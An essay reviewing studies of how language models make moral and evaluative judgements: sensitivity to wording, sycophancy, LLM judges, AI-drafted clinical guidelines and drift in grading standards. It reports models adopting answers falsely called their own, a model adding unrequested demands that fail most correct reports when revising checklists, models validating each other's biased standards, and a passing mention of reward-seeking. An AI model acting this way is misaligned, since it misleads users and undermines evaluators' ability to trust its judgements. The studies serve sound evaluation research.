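Four of the models beat people at identifying missing information. The best, DeepSeek V3, led by 0.22, which gives it about a 55 per cent chance of winning a comparison. But they had been told to look for gaps. In the Reddit study, models could answer that they needed more information. On unaltered posts, they did so in only 0.2 per cent of cases when they explained first and 2.0 per cent when the instructions were in the system prompt. Each post gave one person's side of a quarrel, so there was nearly always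 something important to ask. The models seem able to list missing information on request, but they seldom treat it as a reason to withhold a verdict.

The 12 published cases also contained few distractions, because someone had already chosen what to include. If you find an injured person in the street, you have to work out for yourself that the injury matters and the day of the week doesn't. In a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote new cases that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. Several models now did significantly worse than people at finding the relevant features.

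Newer models have produced a more favourable result. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 short cases. They added irrelevant details to the cases, or put an emotional story or an unrelated chat before the cases. Each model listed the morally relevant features with and without the distraction.

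To compare the lists, the researchers used a program that turns each feature into a vector, a long row of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

The measure matches every feature in one list with the most similar feature in the other and averages the similarity scores. The models' averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. Lists for unrelated cases averaged between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. A very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, sometimes scored no higher than the unrelated lists, so the measure can detect failure.

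This is good evidence that current models don't lose track of a case when someone adds irrelevant material, but weaker evidence that they notice everything important. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, and Kilov and colleagues can't rule out that some of these changes were morally significant. Resemblance to an unrelated case is also an undemanding baseline, and resemblance between two lists for the same clean case would be a stricter one. They also acknowledge that a model that listed "honesty, harm and fairness" every time would score perfectly.

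In the earlier experiment, people judged how good the answers were, while the later one measured only whether the answers stayed the same. The newer result therefore does not show that the earlier one was wrong. The models have improved, but the later test may also have been easier. It did not ask for verdicts, so a model could list the same features each time and still weigh them differently.

### Who is said to hold a view

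A position should carry about the same weight whoever holds it, unless that person knows something relevant. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) tested this on 78 moral dilemmas. Models answered on a seven-point scale, and the researchers then introduced an answer the model had not preferred, without arguing for it.

Older models often adopted the planted answer when the prompt described it as their own. GPT-4o came to favour it in 90 per cent of trials when told that this had been its previous answer, but in 29 per cent when told that some people thought it reasonable. GPT-5.4 adopted its supposed previous answer in only 12 per cent of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 19 per cent. Of the newer models, Qwen-3.7-Max did so most often, at 42 per cent. In further tests with four models, the effect came largely from the word "your".

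The newer models therefore do much better on this version of the wording test. But a grounded judge should also change its mind when it hears a good reason. In another experiment, Wang and Koch gave models arguments for positions at various distances from their own. Most models moved much more towards nearby positions than towards distant ones. Weaker arguments for the distant positions don't explain this, because the effect of distance shrank only slightly after controlling for ratings of the arguments' quality.

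The number of copies agreeing or disagreeing with a model also affected its confidence. When three copies of the same model argued against its first answer, the five more capable models ended up giving that answer less than even odds in 41.5 per cent of trials, compared with 91.5 per cent for the two less capable ones. Several of the stronger models became most confident when one copy supported them and two opposed them. This is a very human reaction, but it is hard to see how having two fewer supporters could be evidence for an answer.

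Wang and Koch conclude that these patterns are inherited from people and not rational. This seems right for distance and headcount. Their experiments were not designed to show whether a strong argument shifts models' verdicts more than a weak one when everything else is equal, which is what we would most like to know.

### Changing the facts

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, studied changes that might deserve a different verdict. In one of their cases, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers altered 302 such dilemmas by spelling out the benefit of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly or replacing strangers with someone's family. They asked 22 models about each version 60 times, using several question forms and both orders of the options, and measured

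$$\text{shift} = \Pr(\text{break the rule} \mid \text{altered case}) - \Pr(\text{break the rule} \mid \text{original case})$$

Averaging over question forms and orders keeps the effects of format from being mistaken for effects of the case. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule when the dilemma was changed to include family, vivid suffering or stated benefits, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. A smaller survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found similar shifts of 12.2 points for family, 10.5 for vivid suffering and 8.3 for stated benefits. Most models responded more to stated benefits than to the other changes, whereas people responded to them least.

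Whether these shifts count as passes depends on the bridge premise. Whether the hostages are family should matter to someone who believes in special duties to relatives, but not to someone who thinks that every life counts equally. A phrase such as "to prevent greater loss of life" may only state what a careful reader had already inferred, and a description of terrified screams may not mean that anyone suffers more. Sauter and Schirmer chose these changes because psychologists have found that they influence people, but that finding doesn't show that the changes should influence them.

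The comparison with people supports the distinction between performance and competence. A small model, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, matched the survey's majority leanings on only 35 per cent of the original dilemmas, yet its shifts in response to vivid suffering correlated with people's at 0.61. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched people on 50 per cent of the originals, but its shifts in response to family ties correlated with theirs at only 0.09. These correlations are rough because they are based on at most 20 dilemmas. Still, a model's agreement with people about a case apparently doesn't show whether its verdict would change when theirs would.

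The researchers also found a way to raise or lower a model's sensitivity to context by adjusting its internal activity. They suggest that a legal system might need less sensitivity and a personal assistant more. Whoever adjusts it would be deciding how much family ties or suffering should count, and would need to defend that decision as a value judgement.

Other experiments change facts that clearly ought to matter. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) used health conversations for which clinicians had written criteria, such as whether an answer gives the correct dose of a suitable drug. For each of 493 criteria, a model wrote one answer meant to meet it and one meant to break it. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then judged both answers.

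In 37.7 per cent of pairs, the judge passed the answer meant to meet the criterion and failed the one meant to break it. It did the opposite in 17.8 per cent and gave both answers the same verdict in 44 per cent. Overall, it passed 59 per cent of the good answers and 40 per cent of the bad ones. It would score about 0.2 on the scale proposed for the news sites, where 0 means the verdicts don't depend on the evidence and 1 means they follow it completely. Another small model wrote the answers, so some may not have met or broken the criterion as intended, although the researchers inspected them by hand. Even so, this is a poor result for a judge that had only one stated criterion to apply.

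### Changing the criterion

Bagaria and colleagues also kept the answers fixed and reversed the criteria. The same judge assessed 1,000 answers from each of two other models, Gemma and Llama. It reversed its verdict on 16.8 per cent of Gemma's answers and 32.2 per cent of Llama's. If a reversed criterion always requires a reversed verdict, both figures should be 100 per cent.

In nearly all the failures, the judge decided that the answer met neither criterion. This happened in 82.4 per cent of Gemma's cases and about 65 per cent of Llama's. The judge hardly ever decided that an answer met both.

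Some of these double failures may have been correct. For example, if a criterion requires the answer to tell a patient to stop taking a medicine, and the reversed criterion requires it to tell her to continue, an answer that never mentions the medicine fails both. Only strict negation, such as "does not tell the patient to stop", guarantees that every answer meets exactly one of the two. The researchers checked that each reversed criterion had the opposite meaning, but an opposite isn't always a strict negation. The judge may also have tended to answer no regardless of the criterion. The experiment gives reason for caution about small judges, but the low percentages don't measure how often this one failed to follow its instructions.

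Bagaria and colleagues had become suspicious of the criteria after training a program to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone. The program's balanced accuracy was between 80 and 88 per cent, on a measure where always guessing the more common verdict scores 50 per cent. This could mean that the judge reacts to the phrasing of a criterion, but it could also mean that some criteria are harder to meet, so most answers fail them. The researchers acknowledge this second explanation, which is why they went on to reverse the answers and the criteria.

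### Older models and human judges

The worst results come from older or smaller models. The four in the Reddit study date from 2024 and early 2025, and the judge in the health study has about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model. The favourable results on irrelevant details and planted answers come mostly from models released in late 2025 and 2026. Current models might reasonably be expected to do better on the remaining tests too, but these studies don't establish that. Long reasoning did little to make the older models more stable. Newer models could also be steadier partly because they respond less to any change, including relevant ones. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer OpenAI and Anthropic models kept more strictly to moral rules and shifted less when the context changed, which is an improvement only if the context shouldn't have affected the verdict.

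None of these studies gave people the tests of viewpoint, question format or reversed criteria, so we don't know how well people would have done. They probably wouldn't have got perfect scores. People's labels for school meals, for example, often depended on whether the question was about features or about a rule. In Sauter and Schirmer's survey, people's verdicts changed about as much as the models' did.

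In a fair comparison, the same people would judge the same Reddit posts twice, some weeks apart, and half of them would see a different format the second time. The other half would show how often people change their minds when the format stays the same. Even if people were as unstable as the models, the consequences could differ. A few hundred people will read a post in different moods and ways, so some of their errors should cancel out. When a company moves its instructions to another part of the prompt, it affects every customer at once. That change altered 39 per cent of GPT-4.1's verdicts.

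## Separating factual findings from value weights

When GPT-4.1 reversed a verdict because researchers had moved its instructions, the new verdict alone could not show whether the model had read the facts differently or given them different importance. It is easier to tell if whoever gives a verdict sets out the facts and the weights separately:

1. List the effects that matter.
2. Estimate the size of each effect, with its uncertainty.
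3. State how much weight each effect gets.
4. Add up the weighted effects to reach a verdict.
5. Report which changes would reverse it.

Kim et al. write their principles in modal logic, but the value premises here are just numbers. Step 4 is the same kind of weighted sum that developers put into rubrics, although a model doesn't always follow its rubric.

### The phone ban in numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. A school estimates that its phone ban raises pupils' learning by 4 points and their well-being by 1, but lowers their autonomy, meaning their control over their own time, by 3. The staff agree that a point of learning matters as much as a point of well-being, so both have a weight of 1. They can't agree how much a point of autonomy matters, so they call its weight *w*. The value of the ban is

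$$4 + 1 - 3w = 5 - 3w$$

The total is positive as long as *w* is below 5/3, or about 1.67. If autonomy matters as much as learning, *w* is 1 and the total is +2, so the school should keep the ban. Then a larger, better study finds that the ban raises learning by only 1 point.

| | Before the new study | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | +4 | +1 |
| Well-being | +1 | +1 |
| Lost autonomy | −3*w* | −3*w* |
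| Total | 5 − 3*w* | 2 − 3*w* |
| Turning point | *w* = 5/3 | *w* = 2/3 |
| Total at *w* = 1 | +2 | −1 |

At *w* = 1 the verdict reverses, and the school should drop the ban. The verdict also reverses for any other *w* between 2/3 and 5/3. People whose *w* is below 2/3 can still support the ban, and people whose *w* is above 5/3 already opposed it.

The study does not show how much autonomy matters. A head teacher who is fond of the ban could get a result in its favour by lowering *w* from 1 to 0.5, but a study of learning gives her no reason to do so. Because the school wrote down its weights beforehand, everyone could see the change. Other evidence might justify a change. If pupils said after a year that they hardly missed the freedom, Anderson could take this as a sign that the school had given it too much weight. Kim and his co-authors would want to know which principle makes the pupils'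 reports relevant.

The estimates are also uncertain. Suppose the first learning estimate has a standard error (the typical size of its error) of 2 points, and the other two estimates have standard errors of 1. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the standard error of the total at *w* = 1 is

$$\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2 + 1^2} \approx 2.4$$

and the chance that the ban does more good than harm is about 79 per cent. If the new study also halves the standard error for learning, the chance falls to about 28 per cent. Dropping the ban is then the better bet, but there is still more than one chance in four that it is a mistake.

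In the last step, the school can change one figure at a time to find what would have reversed its original verdict at *w* = 1. Learning would have to fall below 2, well-being fall below −1, or the loss of autonomy rise above 5. Each is a change of 2 points, which is only one standard error for learning but two for the others. If the school could have funded one more study, it should therefore have studied learning.

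The sum only works for someone willing to trade these goods against each other. A parent who thinks a school has no right to lock up a pupil's property, whatever the benefits, has no finite *w*, and no result about learning will change her mind. Choosing the units is also a value judgement. If a month's progress in learning and one step on a well-being questionnaire each count as one point, somebody has decided that the two are worth the same.

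### How medical panels do it

Medical guidelines often make a similar separation. GRADE is a system for rating the certainty of evidence, from high to very low, and the strength of the recommendations that panels base on it. More than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, use it or have adopted its principles. Its Evidence to Decision framework covers the step from evidence to recommendation. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), which adapts the framework to software engineering, describes two stages. Reviewers first combine the studies and rate their confidence in the results, and a panel of experts then makes a recommendation.

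The panel works through a form from *GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) frameworks* (Alonso-Coello, Schünemann and colleagues, 2016), which covers several types of decision. For each criterion, the panel records its own judgement alongside the research evidence and any further considerations, such as assumptions. The criteria include the size of the good and bad effects, the certainty of the evidence, how much patients value each outcome, cost, fairness, acceptability and feasibility. The form also includes a question about how much less people value future outcomes than present ones, the choice that determined whether three years of phone pouches looked good or bad. Autonomy normally falls under acceptability, but an organisation can make it a separate criterion, as a school considering a phone ban probably should.

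Alonso-Coello and colleagues illustrate the form with an adapted WHO recommendation on bedaquiline, then a new drug for drug-resistant tuberculosis. In the available data, adding the drug was associated with 10 more deaths per 100 patients (range 0 to 89 more), but it also cleared the bacteria from more patients' samples. The panel judged that this benefit outweighed the harms for most patients, though it had little confidence in the data and could not reach a consensus. Ten members voted for that judgement, four voted the opposite and two abstained. The panel recommended the drug only under strict conditions, mainly for patients with few other options, who might be more willing to accept the risk. It planned to revise the recommendation when better data arrived.

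The form keeps the evidence apart from the judgements, which reveals a weak point in the panel's case. Patients cared more about successful treatment and survival than about whether their samples were clear. The case therefore depended on clear samples predicting recovery, which the panel listed as a question for further research. A trial showing that clear samples don't predict recovery would remove much of the reason for using the drug, whatever weight anyone gave to a death. But the form doesn't ask for numerical weights, so it can't be used to calculate a turning point like the school's. The vote also doesn't show whether the four dissenters gave more weight to the deaths or were less convinced of the benefit.

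### Language models on the panel

Developers have begun to use language models for both stages. In *GUIDE*, Lin, Di and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which AI agents search for studies, extract the data, grade the evidence and draft recommendations, while experts check the steps that need judgement. They compared its work with NICE's on 12 questions about eye conditions. They then removed the experts and the agents that check for discrepancies, so GPT-4.1 did each step alone.

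| Task | With experts (%) | Fully automated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting data correctly | 98.0 | 85.3 |
| Matching NICE on risk of bias | 82.8 | 69.5 |
| Matching NICE on certainty of evidence | 86.1 | 68.8 |
| Recommendation exactly consistent with NICE's | 83.3 | 50.0 |

The last row shows a fall from ten questions to six. Some of the losses may come from removing the checking agents, so the table doesn't measure the experts' contribution alone. One error is familiar from the tests of wording. In a sound trial, staff can't know in advance which treatment the next patient will get, and trials often use sealed envelopes to ensure this. The automated system tended to rate a trial as low-risk on this point merely because its report contained the word "sealed", whereas experts noticed that the report left out other necessary details.

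Other studies also find that models are mediocre judges of a trial's weaknesses. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, models' overall ratings matched those in reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, in 57.5 to 70 per cent of cases. In *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, the model agreed with people much more often than some pairs of human reviewers agreed with each other, but less often than the best-matched reviewers, who agreed roughly 80 per cent of the time. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) reports about 90 per cent accuracy on questions from structured guideline recommendations, but only 60 to 70 per cent on those from systematic reviews and the narrative parts of guidelines. Several of these results come from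 GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now old, so current models may well do better.

In *Lessons Learned From AI-Assisted Guideline Generation in Parastomal Hernia Repair*, Śmietański, Zamkowski and Tyszka (2026) gave 52 clinical papers to GPT-5.1 and asked it to write recommendations on nine questions about parastomal hernias. Its recommendations fully or almost fully agreed with the European Hernia Society's on six. This agreement is less impressive because the model also had the society's own guideline, though it was told not to simply copy it. The model and the society disagreed mostly where the evidence was very poor. In those cases, the society usually made no recommendation, while the model made a cautious one, such as to watch and wait when a hernia causes no symptoms.

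Lin and colleagues also used their system to update a real 2017 NICE recommendation against offering multifocal lenses to cataract patients. The work took 192 minutes, including 65 minutes of experts' time. A separate human group took 23 days. Both groups concluded that surgeons should now consider such lenses. Fifteen outside experts, who didn't know where each version came from, gave the two updates average ratings of 3.73 and 3.87 out of 5, and the original 1.53.

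In that update, the AI left cost off the list of outcomes, and the experts had to add it. Later estimates cannot correct for an outcome that nobody listed. The system also simulated part of the value judgement by having two human specialists deliberate with agents playing other doctors, a health service commissioner and a patient. An agent playing a patient may give plausible answers, but it is a poor substitute for asking patients what they would accept.

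Zhang and Fu (2026), in *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*, recommend a stricter division of labour, in which AI systems present what the studies show separately from what doctors should do, and a human panel settles the value judgements. They discuss Quicker, an earlier system whose numerical data extraction was only about 72 per cent precise. They also distinguish the certainty of the evidence from the model's confidence that it has read the evidence correctly. A model can have high confidence in its reading of weak evidence, so weak evidence alone is no reason for it to stop and request help.

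Readers can lose the distinction again if a language model summarises the guideline. A weak recommendation often means that patients with different values could reasonably choose differently. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* raises the concern that language models turn such recommendations into definite advice, which would take the choice away from the patient.

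### Forecasting the effects

Grades of evidence are hard to check because the standard is usually another expert's opinion, whereas forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026, combining each group's forecasts into one. The professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, compared with 20 points a year earlier. If the two groups were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94 per cent of the time.

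Metaculus warned after a similar result in the spring that a gap too small to be statistically significant doesn't prove a tie. Four of the ten professionals also outscored every AI system in the summer, down from nine in the spring. But another forecasting benchmark produced a similar result, which its organisers announced in July 2026 under the title *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on questions that get a clear answer within months.

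To estimate the ban's effect on learning, a school would instead need to forecast next year's test scores both with and without the ban, then subtract one from the other. Only one of these forecasts can be checked against an outcome, because the school will either have a ban or not. A good record of forecasting Tesla's deliveries makes both forecasts more credible, but it is only indirect evidence that the difference between them is right. Forecasting skill doesn't help much with *w* either. An AI system might predict exactly how many pupils will say they resent the ban, but the staff would still have to decide how much that resentment should count.

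### Words that describe and evaluate

Critics of this approach doubt that anyone can settle the facts before considering values. One reason is that many words, like Wallerstein's "trauma", describe and evaluate at once. Philosophers call the ideas behind such words thick concepts, and "cruel" and "courageous" are standard examples.

The school's "lost autonomy" has this problem. Two governors can agree that pupils have no phones from nine until half past three. One enters this as a loss of 3 points. The other enters 0, because they think that scrolling through an endless feed was never autonomy. They disagree about value, but the disagreement is recorded as a difference in factual estimates. The total depends only on the product of the loss and its weight, 3*w* for the first governor, so a small product could mean either that the ban takes away little autonomy or that the school cares little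 about it.

Defenders of the separation can replace the thick word with a plainer description. In medical trials, researchers usually identify "serious adverse events", a term that sounds evaluative, from a list that includes deaths, hospital stays and lasting disabilities. The school could likewise record how many hours pupils spend without phones and how many object, and leave everything else to *w*.

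Some philosophers, including John McDowell, doubt that we can always split a thick concept such as cruelty into a factual part and an evaluative part. They argue that someone who didn't see the point of calling things cruel could not tell which new cases count as cruel. That may be true of cruelty in general, but a study only needs a list of what it will count, fixed before the researchers look at the results, rather than a definition that covers every future case. The list will still reflect a judgement about what is worth counting, but critics can object to a specific item on it, which is harder to do with a word like "trauma".

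### How much proof to demand

The other main objection applies even to the plainest descriptions. The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Values in Science*, traces it to the work of C. West Churchman and Richard Rudner in the 1940s and 1950s. Rudner pointed out that evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be, and that is a value judgement. Philosophers call the danger of such mistakes inductive risk.

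We can work out the required strength in a simple case. Let *p* be the probability that a treatment works. If it works, using it brings a benefit *b*, which patients lose if their doctors wrongly hold back. If it doesn't work, using it does harm *h*. Using the treatment is better than not using it when

$$p\,b > (1 - p)\,h$$

Adding *ph* to both sides gives *p*(*h* + *b*) > *h*, so the threshold is

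$$p = \frac{h}{h + b}$$

If the harm and the benefit are equally large, doctors should act when they are more than 50 per cent sure. For a mild illness that already has a good treatment, a new drug might do nine times as much harm if it fails as good if it works, so the threshold is 90 per cent. If the illness is deadly and nothing else helps, the benefit might be four times the harm, and 20 per cent is enough. Douglas makes the same comparison without the formula. The labeller who needed to be 67 per cent sure before finding that a dog broke the rules was also weighing harm against benefit this way, with the harm twice as large as the benefit.

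In the school's case, the standard of proof depends on the weights. Suppose the ban raises learning either by 4 points or not at all, and the other invented figures are certain. At *w* = 1, keeping the ban gains 2 points if it helps learning and loses 2 if it doesn't, so keeping it is worthwhile only if the school is more than 50 per cent sure that it helps. At *w* = 1.5, keeping the ban gains 0.5 points if it helps and loses 3.5 if it doesn't, so the threshold rises to 87.5 per cent. A school that is 70 per cent sure has enough proof in the first case but not in the second. A researcher who says there is "enough evidence" that bans help learning has therefore picked a standard that suits some people's values and not others'.

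Śmietański and colleagues attribute most of the differences between GPT-5.1 and the hernia society to how much evidence each required before recommending anything, not to conflicting readings of the studies. Watching a painless hernia is fairly safe, so a low standard of proof may be sensible for recommending it. But the researchers don't report telling the model how bad each kind of error would be. If they didn't, the model applied its own standard, and surgeons reading its advice couldn't know what that standard was.

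### Leaving the choice to the user

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses at all. They can report probabilities and let other people apply their own thresholds. A researcher would then tell every school that a hypothesis has a 70 per cent chance of being true, and schools with different values would act differently on the same figure. AI systems that forecast already report probabilities in this way.

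Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports 70 per cent has still decided that the evidence for this figure is good enough. Douglas adds that scientists face similar decisions much earlier, when they classify ambiguous data. The trial reports that mention sealed envelopes and little else are an example. A reviewer who treats the missing details as a flaw may discount a sound trial, while one who ignores them may trust a biased one. Which error is worse depends partly on how the treatment affects people.

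Isaac Levi preferred that all scientists apply the same standards of inference, whatever the social consequences of error. GRADE's common rules partly resemble this. A uniform standard still involves values, because somebody chose it, but readers can find out what it is and allow for it, which they can't do if each reviewer adjusts the standard to the case without saying so.

More recent defenders accept that values enter at many points and want scientists to say where. Brown (2018) describes several versions in *Weaving Value Judgment into the Tapestry of Science*. Kevin Elliott and Daniel McKaughan propose "backtracking", in which scientists are open about the role of values in their work so that other people can substitute different ones. Others want advisers to map several routes from the science to a policy, each based on different values.

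Brown objects that such proposals try to disentangle values from expert judgement and don't help us find out which values are right. He agrees with Anderson that the ideas of value-free science and evidence-free values must be accepted or rejected together. If so, the school shouldn't treat *w* as something everyone may set as they like, because some settings may be mistaken. He also cites preliminary evidence that scientists who acknowledge their values may seem less credible to the public.

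Brown is right that trying out different values doesn't tell us which to adopt. But separating findings from value weights can still show how the evidence affects a verdict. The school's verdict changed when the learning estimate fell, and it would have done so whether or not anyone could prove that *w* should be 1. The objections do show that, besides varying *w*, the staff should repeat the calculation with the doubtful data classified the other way, and with a different measure of autonomy. Those choices matter only if they change the verdict, in which case the staff have found another value judgement to discuss.

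Such checks multiply quickly, since ten choices with two options each give 1,024 versions of the analysis. A human panel that needs 23 days for one version will not attempt them all. A system that takes about three hours could at least try the most important versions, though experts would still have to check its work. But it can vary only the choices somebody has noticed. Douglas mentions early research on primates, in which scientists followed accepted methods but their sexist assumptions kept them from seeing other explanations. Feminist scholars had to point out those assumptions before anyone could test what difference they made.

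## How standards of judgement drift away from evidence

Standards of judgement drift when people or systems apply them differently without new evidence to justify the change. A head teacher may expect less of her phone ban each year because she is tired of arguing about it, and a company may replace the model that grades its chatbot without checking whether the new one grades in the same way. By contrast, scientists have a good reason to judge explanations by a different standard when critics expose a hidden assumption, as feminist scholars did in research on primates.

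### Learning while grading

People who grade a language model's outputs nearly always revise their criteria as they go. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes nine experienced developers who tried EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for such outputs. In one task, the model had to list the people, companies and other things named in a set of tweets. Two developers began by failing any list that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the lists varied, both wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Others wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output. Although grading requires criteria, the developers had to grade outputs to find out what theirs were.

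The study calls all of this "criteria drift", but some of it is learning. A developer who finds a fault she hadn't anticipated and adds a check for it has learned more about how outputs can fail. Teachers do the same when they update a marking scheme after reading the first thirty essays, and careful teachers then re-mark those thirty. It is less clear that lowering the bar for proper nouns was learning, because the developers may have just got used to what the model produced. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises this worry about its own participants. Some of their earlier concerns faded once they were reviewing real outputs, perhaps because the examples had narrowed their attention.

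Sticking to a criterion isn't always better. One of the EvalGen developers twice failed an output that seemed acceptable, just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos called a series of theories progressive if it predicted new facts and some of the predictions came true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which astronomers saw in 1758, after Halley's death. Lakatos called a series degenerating if its supporters met each failed prediction by adding an explanation that covered the failure and predicted nothing else.

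A standard for grading lists makes no empirical predictions itself, but people usually have a reason for changing it, and that reason may have consequences that nobody has checked. Suppose developers grade a model's lists of proper nouns, and they start accepting lists with a stray common noun because they think it does no harm. If they are right, people who work from those lists should make no more mistakes than people who work from clean ones, which the developers can test. If their only reason is that the model keeps including common nouns, the change merely reclassifies the failure as acceptable and gives them no prediction to test.

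The same test applies to a larger evaluative framework. Suppose a school judges its phone ban by pupils' well-being and finds that well-being fell in the first year. The head teacher then adds the principle that a hard year builds character. She may mean that these pupils will cope better with setbacks in their third year than pupils at similar schools without a ban. That prediction could be false, so her framework gains some support if it comes true. But if she would count even a bad third year in the ban's favour, because it builds more character, she has driven the inquiry to a predetermined conclusion, which is what Anderson warned against.

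The head teacher can't use the test to decide whether resilience is worth a year of unhappiness, and someone with cruel values could make excellent predictions. Lakatos thought that a degenerating programme could recover, so one defensive revision proves little, though a long run of them is much more worrying.

### When the judge is replaced

Automated grading adds ways for a standard to change without anyone deciding to change it. A model judge may interpret the same rubric differently from case to case. Asgari, Ying and colleagues note in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) that some researchers try to prevent this by locking the rubric into a fixed specification. Small changes to a rubric's wording can also change which answers a judge rates higher, even when the criteria seem to stay the same.

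Companies also replace the judge when a new version comes out. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common expectation that newer judges are stricter. They gave old and new versions of three openly available models the same machine-learning research proposals, whose faults human reviewers had already identified. The new Qwen model was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than the old one. The new Gemma model was stricter by 0.3 on a small set of test cases, but by only 0.11 on a larger pool, which could be chance. The new Mistral model gave the same score to 93 per cent of the larger pool, and switching to it replaced 59 per cent of the proposals in the top 30 per cent.

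Zhang and Yang explain why a shift in the average can be misleading by writing a judge's score for a proposal *x* as

$$s(x) = g\big(w \cdot z(x) + b\big)$$

Here *z* is the judge's assessment of *x* on each criterion, such as soundness or novelty, *w* is the weight of each criterion, *b* is a general tendency to be generous or harsh, and *g* converts the total into a score. If only *b* changes, every total moves by the same amount, so the order stays the same and a company can correct for the change. If *w* changes, the order of some proposals changes, and the company has to score everything again. In effect, the new judge applies different values from the old one, although nobody chose them. If *g* becomes flat, as seems to have happened with Mistral, different proposals get the same score, and the company should not use the judge.

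The new Mistral model's scores no longer reflected the defects it found, though it still wrote a different, specific justification for each proposal. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it still listed more for the flawed proposals than for the sound ones.

The researchers also gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma identical packets of facts about each proposal. This hardly narrowed the gap between versions, and the results rule out a reduction of 0.14 standard deviations or more. Different information therefore does not fully explain the gap. However, the new Qwen and Gemma models separated sound proposals from flawed ones much more clearly than their predecessors did on the test cases. The human reviewers' findings would justify preferring the new versions, but a company would know this only if it had checked.

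### Models that agree with each other

A model can also rewrite the rubric. Asgari and colleagues invented 12 company computer systems with known security weaknesses and graded reports on them using checklists, passing a report only if it met every item. They then asked a model four times to review each checklist for gaps and ambiguities.

The hand-written checklists passed 35 of 36 correct reports. After Claude Opus 5.5 had revised them, they passed 2 of 36 in one run and 4 of 36 in another. The model had added demands that were never part of the task, mostly for advice on fixing the weaknesses. Such demands do a lot of damage when a report has to meet all of them. If ten items each wrongly fail 5 per cent of correct reports, independently of one another, the share that passes is

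$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

and no single item looks unreasonable.

Revision could also make a checklist too lenient. One set of checklists, which a model had improved using labelled examples, included a question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the system. Opus deleted this question from almost all of them and called it vague in one note. Before the revisions, the checklists caught every report that left out a weakness the checklist's author had not anticipated. Afterwards, they caught 25 per cent of these reports in one run and 8 per cent in the other.

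Testing the checklists on examples written by a model did not reveal such problems. Asgari and colleagues started with checklists that a model had written and that passed only 5.6 per cent of correct reports. The model then wrote 72 test reports, stating which should pass, and a second model graded them. The grades matched the intended verdicts on at least 71 reports in every round, yet after three rounds the checklists' pass rate for correct reports had not changed. The first model had written its "good" reports to its own standard, including the unwanted advice, so the agreement showed only that the two models used similar standards. A single revision based on 36 correctly labelled reports raised the pass rate for correct reports to more than 80 per cent.

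Using invented systems makes this experiment clean but artificial. Asgari and colleagues found the same kind of drift with two public, human-labelled datasets. In one, the share of faithful answers that passed fell from 71 to 46 per cent after a single round of self-review. All the judges and revisers were Claude models, so other model families might drift less or in another direction.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) similarly warn that using models to evaluate models can add uncertainty unless researchers check the results against people or real tasks. The problem would get worse if developers also used a drifting checklist as a training reward, because training would favour reports with the unwanted advice. A reward-seeking model would be especially likely to supply it.

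### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

A company that uses one model to grade another faces a practical puzzle when scores fall. The system may have got worse, or the judge may have become stricter. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes to tell them apart with an anchor set, a fixed collection of old answers with fixed human labels. The method works as follows:

1. Before monitoring starts, set aside some answers that people have scored, and never change the answers or the scores.
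2. Have the judge score them all, and record the average gap between its scores and the human ones.
3. While the judge grades new answers, regularly slip in an anchor, chosen at random, for it to score again.
4. Raise a "judge" alarm if the gap has moved away from its starting value, and a "system" alarm if scores on new answers have fallen.
5. If both alarms go off, blame the judge, unless the system alarm came first by more than a set number of answers.

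Suppose a company's chatbot averages 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, then drops to 0.65. The figures here are invented.

| | Before | If the system changed | If the judge changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's average on new answers | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Judge's average on anchors | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| People's average on anchors | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gap on anchors | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.08 |

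Unlike the new answers, the anchors can be used to tell whether the chatbot has got worse or the judge has changed. The anchors date from last year, so a worse chatbot can't affect them, and only a change in the judge can move the gap.

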